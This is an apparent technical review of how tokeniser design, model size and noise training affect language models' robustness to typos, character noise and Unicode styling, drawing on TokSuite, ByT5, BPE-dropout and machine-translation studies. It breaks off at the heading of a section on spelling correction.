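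Xing and colleagues also compared vectors for clean and corrupted sentences. A sentence with scrambled letters had a similarity of 0.88 to the original with image input and 0.60 with text. But the image vectors were almost as similar (0.86) when "coffee" became "java" and "savoring the rich aroma and warmth" became "the rich people warmth and". Those changes destroyed the meaning, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that the model understood the scrambled words. On a separate test of character manipulation, in which the model has to restore a scrambled word, SeeTok scored 12.5% and text input 10.9%.

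The noise test covers only one small model and one way of rendering text, so its results may not apply to text-compression systems such as Glyph and DeepSeek-OCR (both 2025), which use images to shorten a model's input. Differences in rendering can matter more than typos usually do. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that changing the font alone can move a vision-language model's accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, while a monospaced font and inverted colours, both common in training images, had very little effect.

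## TokSuite: fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Pairs of models such as ByT5 and mT5, or PIXEL and BERT, differ in their layers, training text or training task as well as their input units. To isolate the effect of the tokeniser, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with different tokenisers, kept almost everything else the same, and built a benchmark of altered questions to test them. They released the models and benchmark, together called TokSuite, in December 2025 and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

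### A shared starting point

A model's weights start as random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers end up slightly different even with the same training. The fourteen models have the same layers, so Altıntaş and colleagues could give those layers identical starting weights. The embedding tables differ because each tokeniser has its own list of tokens. To match them where possible, the researchers merged the fourteen vocabularies into one, treating two tokens as the same if they spell the same bytes, and gave each entry in the merged list a starting vector. They then gave each model the vectors for its own tokens, so a token such as "doctor" starts with the same vector in every model that has it.

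The layers follow the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and hold about a billion parameters. Each model trained for 100,000 steps, with 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, for a total of about 105 billion tokens. English made up 40% of the tokens, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi 15% each.

The models still differ in two ways because of their tokenisers. First, a larger vocabulary needs larger embedding tables, so the models vary in size. The smallest has 1.3 billion parameters and the largest has 2.3 billion, according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026). Second, the fixed number of training tokens covers 452 gigabytes of text for the Llama-3.2 version but only 100 for the byte-level ByT5 version, which is both the smallest of the fourteen models and the one trained on the least text.

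Altıntaş and colleagues argue that all the models are comparably well trained, because their losses in bits per byte ended up close together. Bits per byte is the number of bits it takes to encode a text with the model's predictions, divided by the text's length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure favours some tokenisers before a model has learned anything. An untrained model that gives all V tokens the same probability needs log₂ V bits per token, so:

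bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ V

With the 256 byte values as tokens, the result is 1 × 8 = 8. With 50,000 tokens that cover 4.5 bytes each on average, it is 15.6/4.5, or about 3.5. Similar losses after training therefore don't prove that the models learned the same amount. Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 models with different tokenisers from another study, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks (from 0.02 to −0.30).

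### Easy questions in many spellings

The benchmark starts from 40 English questions with four options each, such as "The capital of France is" (Paris, London, Berlin or Rome). Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that more than 70% of the fourteen models answered correctly, because noise can't do much harm when a model doesn't know the answer. Native speakers translated the questions into the other four languages and prepared altered versions that a user might type. Some contain typos. Others replace Turkish letters with those on an English keyboard, use old spellings such as "Japane", or print the question in decorative characters. Another 64 questions on maths and science, with their altered versions, bring the benchmark to 4,941 items.

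TokSuite scores each option by the log-probability that the model gives it, divided by the option's length in bytes. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. Most alterations affect only the question, so a model has to read misspelled text but not produce it.

The table gives clean accuracy and relative accuracy drops for ten of the models. "Noise" combines keyboard slips, scan errors, typos such as "doctro", deletions, removed spaces and invisible or lookalike characters, though not every language has every kind.

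| Tokeniser | Text read (GB) | Clean accuracy | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Unicode styling | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 216 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 477 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 279 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
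| BLOOM | 438 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 467 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 264 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 | 452 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 468 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 437 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all 14 | 372 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

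The last column is a poor guide to how well a model handles typos, because only two of the eleven categories in the average are noise. The others include accents, word endings and mathematical notation.

Noise seems to do more harm in other languages than in English. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to the way subword tokenisers break up damaged words, especially in languages such as Turkish, where one word can carry several endings. If the space in "gün sayısı" ("day count") moves one letter to the right, Llama-3.2's tokeniser splits the phrase into gü + ns + ay + ısı. However, one test exaggerates the gap between languages. Removing the spaces from Chinese written in Latin letters causes an average drop of 0.53, but the same Latin spelling with spaces causes a drop of 0.60, so the harm comes from the unfamiliar script rather than the missing spaces. Keyboard slips, which the benchmark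 includes in all five languages, cause drops of 0.18 in English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi.

### How much could be chance

With 40 questions, each answer is worth 2.5 percentage points. For example, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that a different way of training a very small model raised its accuracy on TokSuite's keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5%. Those percentages correspond to 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain was five questions.

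To see how much the starting weights matter, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser from three random seeds. The drops under English noise were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14, and the average drops over all categories were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Nine of the fourteen tokenisers have average drops in that range. One of the three models is also the Llama-3.2 model in the main comparison, but its drop under English noise is given there as 0.15 rather than 0.09, and the paper doesn't explain why. A gap of about 0.05 between two tokenisers in one category is therefore too small to interpret.

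The significance tests are inconclusive. Altıntaş and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for differences as small as 0.027 on English noise. But if they compared two tokenisers on the six kinds of English noise, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used couldn't have given a p-value below 0.03. They also resampled their results 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. If they ran the test on those resamples, the p-value would depend on how many they drew.

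There is better evidence that the choice of tokeniser has some effect. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained models with 54 tokenisers and repeated the training for five of them with different seeds. Accuracy on TokSuite's questions varied more between tokenisers than between seeds. No tokeniser gave the best text prediction in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. The study measures overall performance, not how much performance a model loses to noise.

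### TokenMonster

TokenMonster has the lowest average drop, 0.17, the only one clearly outside the range of the three seeds. It has only 32,000 tokens and was built for English. Most tokenisers fix each token as they move through a text, but TokenMonster looks ahead and revises its choices. It also uses the same token for a word with and without a leading space, and converts capitals to lowercase.

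Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains the result, since the model is given fewer versions of each word. The results for capitals fit this explanation. When the text was capitalised, the average drop was 0.14 and XGLM's was 0.32, while TokenMonster's accuracy rose slightly. It is less clear why consistency would help with misspellings, which still break a word into unfamiliar pieces. TokenMonster did well with deleted letters (0.04) but was among the four worst models with keyboard slips (0.22).

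TokenMonster's low clean accuracy also helps its score. The Llama-3.2 version answers every clean English question correctly, so noise can only lower its accuracy. TokenMonster gets 12% of these questions wrong, and noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of its losses.

TokenMonster is no more accurate than Llama-3.2 on noisy text. Its clean English accuracy of 88% and relative drop of 0.10 leave it with about 79% on noisy English, compared with 85% for Llama-3.2. Across all categories, the same rough calculation gives 63% for TokenMonster and 64% for Llama-3.2. But guessing alone doesn't explain TokenMonster's small drop. English noise removes about 14% of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 20% of Llama-3.2's lead.

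### ByT5 without its deeper encoder

In Google's experiments, ByT5 had a deeper encoder than mT5, which may have contributed to its robustness. TokSuite's version of ByT5 has the same layers as the other thirteen models. This table shows the relative drop for each kind of English noise.

| Tokeniser | Keyboard slips | Scan errors | Deletions | Removed spaces | Typos | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
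| ByT5 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| TokenMonster | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Aya | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

ByT5's overall drop under English noise is 0.14, against a mean of 0.15, but without homoglyphs it is no better than average. On typos it drops 0.17, twice as much as Llama-3.2, though that gap is only about three questions if the set has around 40. The rankings are also unstable. Comma has the smallest drop of all fourteen models on keyboard slips and one of the largest on typos, although both are ordinary typing errors.

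ByT5 did better than average on the spelling mistakes that people make when they don't know a word or confuse it with another, such as "weak" for "week". Its drop was 0.06, the lowest of the fourteen, against a mean of 0.14. It also did better than average in Turkish and Chinese. Its drop was 0.13 on keyboard slips in Turkish and 0.11 on scan errors in Chinese, against a mean of 0.24 for each. In Italian and Farsi, its results on keyboard slips were average or slightly worse.

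These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that subword tokens cause most of the harm from typos, at least in English. However, ByT5 matched the subword models' robustness after training on less than a quarter as much text as most of them. It might have done better with more, but nobody has tested that.

Among the subword models, a narrower version of the idea has some support. Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more affected by noise. mBERT's tokeniser splits 10% of English words and Aya's splits 15%, and their drops under English noise are 0.18 and 0.19. Comma's splits 34% and TokenMonster's 56%, with drops of 0.11 and 0.10. Across all fourteen tokenisers, the rank correlation between the share of split words and the drop is about −0.7. A model that often builds words from pieces may cope better when a typo breaks a word up. But the drops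 are close together, and Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between such measures and results on the benchmark as a whole.

### Unicode styling

Decorative characters do more damage than any other alteration, with an average drop of 0.53. XGLM's drop is only 0.11, and here the cause is clear. Its tokeniser applies NFKC, the normalisation that replaces stylistic variants with plain characters, before it splits the text. Altıntaş and colleagues tested some styles that NFKC can undo and others that it can't:

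| Style | NFKC undoes it | XGLM | ByT5 | Mean of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Yes | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Double-struck letters | Yes | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Letters in circles or brackets | Yes | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Added accents | No | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Hyphens between letters | No | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Upside-down letters | No | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

XGLM is far ahead on the first three but has no advantage on the rest. Few results in TokSuite connect a single feature of a tokeniser to robustness so directly. The original 564-million-parameter XGLM, trained on different data, also has a drop of 0.11.

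Reading bytes doesn't help, because a styled letter has different bytes from a plain one. In UTF-8, a plain "a" is the single byte 97, while a full-width "ａ" is the three bytes 239, 189 and 129. ByT5 would have to learn that the two are related from text that contains both, and such text is rare.

A developer could apply NFKC to the input of any model without changing its tokeniser, if superscripts and similar details don't matter. XGLM's tokeniser also reduces tabs and line breaks to single spaces, which makes it unsuitable for program code.

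### Reading bytes from a subword model

A subword model can produce byte-level probabilities without retraining. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this on the model with Gemma-2's tokeniser, using a method by Phan and colleagues that calculates the probability of the next byte from the probabilities of the tokens. The method removes some of the bias caused by where the prompt's last token ends.

| | Gemma-2 | With byte-level probabilities |
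|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Clean accuracy, English | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Average drop | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Drop, English noise | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Drop, noise in other languages | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Drop, Unicode styling | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The average drop shrinks to TokenMonster's level, but the model does worse on both clean and noisy text. With the method, its accuracy on noisy English falls from about 82% to 66%. The method is supposed to give probabilities equivalent to the original model's, so a loss of 21 points on clean questions is surprising, and Altıntaş and colleagues don't say what caused it. The method also took several hours to score 40 questions, compared with a few minutes for ordinary scoring.

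### Does the tokeniser matter more than size?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser's design affects robustness more than a model's size, training time or data do. They trained the Llama-3.2 version at three sizes and also tested 20 published models from other developers. The table gives relative drops, except in the first row.

| | 300M | 1B | 7B | Mean of 20 published models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
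| Clean accuracy | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Noise, English | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Unicode styling | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Average drop | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The claim holds for Unicode styling, where robustness doesn't improve with size at all, but not for noise. The drop under English noise is 0.11 smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, while the fourteen tokenisers differ by at most 0.09. Altıntaş and colleagues mention noise as an exception, but it is the category closest to everyday typing errors. Their noise results agree with Chai and colleagues' finding that size helps against typos.

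Longer training seems to help too. Several of the published models have the same tokeniser as a TokSuite model. The drop under English noise is 0.08 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 0.15 for TokSuite's version (or 0.09, by the figure in the seed test). Google's Gemma 2 2B trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as TokSuite's version, and its drop is 0.02, compared with 0.16 for TokSuite's. In the Qwen3 family, the drop falls from 0.12 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.01 at 4 billion, and larger versions stay close to zero. The shared tokeniser can't explain the gaps between the published models and TokSuite's, but the models differ in data and design as well as in the amount of training.

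The easy questions may exaggerate the improvement. A strong model probably gives "Paris" such a large lead over the other options that a few wrong letters can't change its answer. A harder benchmark could show larger drops for the same models.

### Training on the same text

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four of the models on identical text, so the number of tokens varied instead. Comma took 162,000 steps to process the text that Llama-3.2 processed in 100,000.

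| Tokeniser | English noise, same tokens | English noise, same text | Average drop, same tokens | Average drop, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Comma | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The results suggest that these four tokenisers hardly differ in robustness and that Comma's lead in the main comparison was mostly chance. Although the tokenisers are different, their average drops with the same text are almost equal, and Comma's lead disappeared even though the new model trained for longer. The TokSuite paper instead takes the similar averages as evidence that the tokeniser determines robustness and the amount of training doesn't, but this fits the results less well.

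This test left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, the two tokenisers whose results most need it. ByT5 would need about 450,000 training steps to process as much text as Llama-3.2.

### BLT and Bolmo on the same questions

Three of the published models read bytes and group them into patches. Each trained mainly on English or did much better in it, so the table covers English only. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of it that the model kept.

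| Model | Input | Clean accuracy | Drop, English noise | Accuracy on noisy text (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT-1B | Byte patches | 0.97 | 0.06 | 91% |
| Bolmo-7B | Byte patches | 0.90 | 0.11 | 80% |
| Bolmo-1B | Byte patches | 0.65 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Subword tokens | 1.00 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Subword tokens | 0.97 | 0.08 | 89% |
| GPT-2 | Subword tokens | 0.62 | 0.18 | 51% |

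BLT-1B is about as robust as the two Llama models, and its drop equals the average for the 20 published models. This is less impressive than BLT's clear lead on noisy HellaSwag, but that test used much heavier noise and compared BLT with a subword model trained on the same data. In other languages, BLT-1B drops 0.23 under noise, more than the average of 0.16.

The Bolmo models do worse. Bolmo-1B drops more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models and ends up level with GPT-2. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that models which learn where to divide the text may inherit the weaknesses of a tokeniser. This is plausible for Bolmo, whose patches copy the boundaries of a subword tokeniser, but Bolmo's low accuracy even on the clean questions suggests a more general weakness. The tests don't include Olmo 3, the subword model that was converted to bytes to make Bolmo-7B, so they can't show whether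 the conversion made it more or less robust.

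## Training subword models on typos and on varied segmentations

In TokSuite, tokeniser choice affected robustness to English typos less than model size did. A developer can also keep the tokeniser and change the training, by adding misspelled text or by splitting correctly spelled text into tokens in several ways. Both methods have been used in machine translation.

### Early translation systems

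*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three systems that translate into English. Nematus reads BPE subword tokens, and char2char reads and writes single characters. charCNN builds one vector per word with a convolutional network whose filters each span six characters.

Belinkov and Bisk added four kinds of artificial noise to TED talks, including swapping two inner letters in every word of at least four letters, shuffling all the letters in every word, and replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring key. They also collected natural errors from Wikipedia corrections and essays by language learners, and replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling with one of these errors, which changed 40% of German words and 51% of Czech ones. The table gives BLEU scores for systems trained on clean text.

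| | Clean | Swaps | Full shuffle | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| German: char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German: charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Czech: Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| Czech: char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech: charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

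The character-based systems did better than Nematus with swaps and wrong keys, but their translations were still nearly useless. With natural errors in Czech, Nematus had the highest score of the three. The comparison is uneven, because Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves, on TED talks, and used published versions of the other two. The noise is also far heavier than ordinary typing errors, though a German speaker had no trouble translating a paragraph of scrambled words that all three systems failed to translate.

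Another model ignores the order of letters. It represents each word by the average of its character vectors, which is the same for "doctor" and "doctro". In French, this model scored 34.3 on both clean and scrambled text, about eight points below charCNN's score on clean text. Wrong-key typos still reduced its score to 4.3, because a new letter changes the average.

### Which training noise carries over

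Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. These are the BLEU scores for German:

| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Full shuffle | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swaps | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Full shuffle | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Wrong keys | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
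| Full shuffle, wrong keys and natural errors | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training a model on one kind of noise almost completely solved the problem for that kind but helped little with most others. The exception was that a model trained on words with shuffled letters could also handle swapped letters, though the reverse wasn't true. In the model trained on shuffled letters, the weights within each filter were nearly equal, so it was close to averaging the characters.

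The score of 34.6 for natural errors is probably optimistic. The training and test errors came from the same lists, which cover only 1,344 German words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. This model did much worse on clean text than on misspelled text, so it may have memorised the misspellings.

None of the artificial noise prepared the model for natural errors. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters. The artificial noise didn't include deletions.

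In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) added synthetic typos to the training data. Each word had a 10% chance of a character deletion, 10% of an insertion, 10% of a replacement and 10% of a swap, which left 60% of words intact. The errors changed on each pass through the data. The model built word vectors from characters, and the test errors came from lists of natural misspellings that it had not trained on.

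| German words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained on artificial noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest rate of misspelling, noise training recovered half of the BLEU lost to misspellings in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. When only 2.4% of German words were misspelled, it raised the score by 0.2 BLEU, less than the 0.7 by which it lowered the score on clean German text. Deletions were the most important type of training noise. Leaving them out reduced the German score at the highest rate from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps reduced it only to 23.1. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions teach the model to recognise letters at unusual distances from one another.

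On Reddit posts, noise training made almost no difference. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these posts contain relatively few misspellings. Many of the unusual forms are new words or abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", which don't resemble random single-letter errors.

### Sampling segmentations during training

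Subword models may also fail on typos because they have seen each word split in only one way. Subword regularisation, which Kudo introduced together with the Unigram tokeniser, changes the segmentation at random each time the model trains on a sentence. The tokeniser finds the l most probable segmentations and chooses segmentation xᵢ with probability:

P(xᵢ)^α / Σⱼ P(xⱼ)^α

The sum covers all l candidates, and α controls how much the choice favours the most likely ones. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 1, the tokeniser chooses the first 80% of the time. With α = 0.1, it chooses the first only 53% of the time, so the model sees both often. After training, the model can use the most probable segmentation as usual.

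Varying the segmentation doesn't change the letters, so it can be used on the translations a model learns to write as well as on its input. Adding typos to those translations would teach the model to misspell.

Kudo's method needs a tokeniser that assigns probabilities to segmentations, which BPE doesn't do. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a simpler way to vary BPE:

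1. Split the word into characters and list every merge that could apply.
2. Remove each merge from the list with probability p, usually 0.1.
3. Apply the highest-priority merge that remains, then make a new list and repeat.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

Ordinary BPE keeps "unrelated" as one token. BPE with dropout skips each merge with probability p, so the word can become un + rel + ated, un + relat + ed, or u + n + relate + d. Once the word has been merged into un + related, only one merge is left, so with p = 0.1 dropout would stop there 10% of the time. With p = 0 the method is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 it produces single characters. Very high values don't work, because the model trains on pieces close to single characters and then receives ordinary tokens when it is used.

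Random segmentation makes training sentences about 1.25 times longer. The model still translates with ordinary BPE, so it runs at about the same speed, which is a practical advantage over byte input. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) extends random segmentation to WordPiece, for example by splitting "characteristics" into "characteristic" and "s".

On clean text, Provilkov and colleagues improved on ordinary BPE by 0.5 to 2.4 BLEU in all 12 translation directions. The gains were largest with little training data. With 16 million English-to-French sentence pairs, dropout on the English side added 0.45 BLEU, but dropout on both sides lowered the score by 0.7. On misspelled input, Provilkov and colleagues report gains of up to 2 BLEU even with large training sets.

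### Varied segmentations and misspelled input

A single wrong letter can change the meaning of a translation. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Finnish sentence that means "It certainly seems probable". When "tuntuu" was misspelled as "tumtuu", the model translated the sentence as "It will probably darken quite probably".

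They compared BPE, BPE-dropout and Kudo's sampling in eight translation directions, with 2.9 to 29.3 million training pairs. Each test word had a 10% chance of having one letter deleted, inserted or replaced, except in Japanese, where that chance applied to each character. The table gives BLEU scores for English to German and the relative drop in BLEU for several directions.

| | BPE | Kudo's sampling | BPE-dropout |
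|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, clean | 39.7 | 39.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German, misspelled | 29.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Relative drop, English to German | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Relative drop, German to English | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Relative drop, English to Finnish | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mean relative drop, all eight directions | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

BPE-dropout had the smallest drop in every translation direction and ordinary BPE the largest. On average, BPE-dropout removed 38% of the loss, although it adds no misspellings to the training text. Scores on clean text were nearly the same, so the improvement doesn't come from a generally better translation model. This is good evidence that unfamiliar token combinations cause part of the harm from typos, and that training can reduce this part without a new tokeniser.

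The comparison between the two sampling methods is less certain. Niu and colleagues segmented the training text in advance and, for Kudo's method, sampled one segmentation per sentence. Kudo's original procedure samples a new one at every training step, which might have worked better.

Neither method consistently improved translation of real informal text. On Reddit posts translated from English to French, BPE scored 34.2 and BPE-dropout 33.4. On French reviews translated into English, the scores were 31.0 and 31.3. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training text may already have contained common misspellings. If so, random segmentation would have less to add for models trained on large amounts of web text.

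There is less evidence for language models than for translation. Chai and colleagues found that BPE-dropout reduced the harm from typos, but *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* reported a gain of only five more correct answers on keyboard errors.

### Noise training in newer models

Tao and colleagues, who had measured how typos disturb the token sequence, also continued training the upper layers of up to nine decoder-only models on noisy text. They compared the models' next-word probabilities after clean and noisy sentences. With 10% character noise, the training reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between these probabilities from 0.30 to 0.17.

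Training on word-level noise instead of character noise also reduced the divergence under character noise to 0.17, though with six models rather than nine. Much of the gain may therefore not depend on learning to read misspellings. A lower divergence also does not necessarily mean better predictions, since a model that ignored its input would have a divergence of zero. Divergence under word noise changed little, from 0.17 to 0.15.

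Task accuracy is a better test. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on instructions, with and without character noise. They trained all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they trained only added weights, about 0.5% of the total. The tasks were SST-2, which has two possible answers, and AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each character noise rate.

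| Model, task and fine-tuning text | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AG News, clean | 67 | 68 | 67 | 63 | 62 | 46 |
| 1.5B, AG News, noisy | 68 | 65 | 69 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 1.5B, SST-2, clean | 90 | 85 | 79 | 81 | 71 | 57 |
| 1.5B, SST-2, noisy | 87 | 83 | 77 | 76 | 68 | 62 |
| 7B, AG News, clean | 76 | 78 | 76 | 78 | 76 | 61 |
| 7B, AG News, noisy | 72 | 73 | 73 | 72 | 71 | 66 |
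| 7B, SST-2, clean | 91 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 71 | 55 |
| 7B, SST-2, noisy | 91 | 89 | 88 | 79 | 77 | 74 |

The best result was for the larger model on SST-2, where accuracy rose by 5, 6 and 19 percentage points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and clean accuracy stayed at 91%. Tao and colleagues say clean accuracy was essentially unchanged in general, but it fell by 3 points for the smaller model on SST-2 and by 4 for the larger one on AG News. In both cases, noise training also lowered accuracy at every noise rate up to 20%.

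Noise training gives better results in all four comparisons at a noise rate of 30%, which damages 83% of five-letter words. At 5%, it does so in only one, by a single point. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the smaller model's SST-2 accuracy without noise training rose from 79% to 81% when the noise increased. Still, these results give little reason to expect this kind of fine-tuning to help when a message contains only a few typos.

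Noise training also widened the spread between the models' responses to character noise from 4.9% to about 12%, so one model's results are a poor guide to how much another will gain. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers on pairs of clean and noisy text, the noise measure improved but task accuracy fell to almost zero. Making the training steps a tenth of the size preserved clean accuracy and added 5–8 points on SST-2, but models that were already robust did not improve.

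One study of embedding models replaced half of the matching sentence pairs in BERT's contrastive training with pairs of a clean sentence and its misspelled version. At 10% character noise, BERT then kept 59% of its clean score, up from 52%. CANINE, a character-level model in the same study, kept 70% without any noise training. Training on character noise helped BERT only with character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked just as well against character noise, and the model stayed robust to missing words.

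### Subword vectors that reflect spelling

Another approach keeps subword units but gives similar vectors to pieces with similar spellings. *Tokenization with Factorized Subword Encoding* (Samuel and Øvrelid, 2023) replaced each token's single ID with three numbers from 0 to 255. A small network learns the numbers by compressing words and reconstructing their spelling. The word "melon" becomes 30, 255, 209, and the "melon" in "watermelon" becomes 45, 255, 209, so the two share their last two numbers.

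The language model has a small embedding table for each of the three positions and adds the vectors it looks up in them. Pieces that share numbers therefore share part of their representation, unlike ordinary tokens, which each have a separate vector. The tables have about 0.6 million parameters in total, compared with over 23 million for BERT's vocabulary.

Samuel and Øvrelid tested this system, called Factorizer, by fine-tuning English models on clean text and then evaluating them on text with characters deleted, repeated or changed in case. As noise increased, Factorizer's accuracy fell more slowly than a BPE model's on part-of-speech tagging and grammatical parsing. The two models' accuracy fell equally on finding the dictionary form of a word. Samuel and Øvrelid report these results only in a graph.

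Two of the three kinds of noise keep every original letter, and byte-level models also have their largest advantage on those two. Samuel and Øvrelid used the parameters saved on the vocabulary to add three layers, so depth may have contributed to the result, as it may have for ByT5. On GLUE, which tests understanding of clean text, Factorizer was no better than BPE on average.

*A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning* (Islam, Aguilar and colleagues, 2022) removes the vocabulary. A small network reads a word's characters, marks where each piece begins, and combines the character vectors in each piece into one vector. It was trained to reproduce the splits of a Unigram tokeniser, except that it had to keep a word whole if more than half of its Unigram pieces were single letters.

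| Word | Unigram | Neural tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| tricycles | t + r + i + cycle + s | tricycle + s |
| workshop | workshop | workshop |
| trycycles | t + r + y + cycle + s | trycycle + s |
| worksops | works + o + p + s | worksops |
| swiming | swim + ing | swiming |

Islam and colleagues misspelled up to 70% of the words in an English test of whether one sentence implies another. The model with the neural tokeniser lost accuracy as noise increased but remained more accurate than models with BPE, Unigram and WordPiece. It was already ahead on clean text, with 60.6% against 57.9–58.7% for the others and about 33% for guessing. All the models were small and trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to large pre-trained models.

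A second version, which used the neural tokeniser to build an ordinary fixed vocabulary, was much less robust to noise. This suggests that building vectors from characters matters more than where the token boundaries fall. But the second version also replaced every piece outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token, which byte fallback would have avoided.

### Correcting the spelling first

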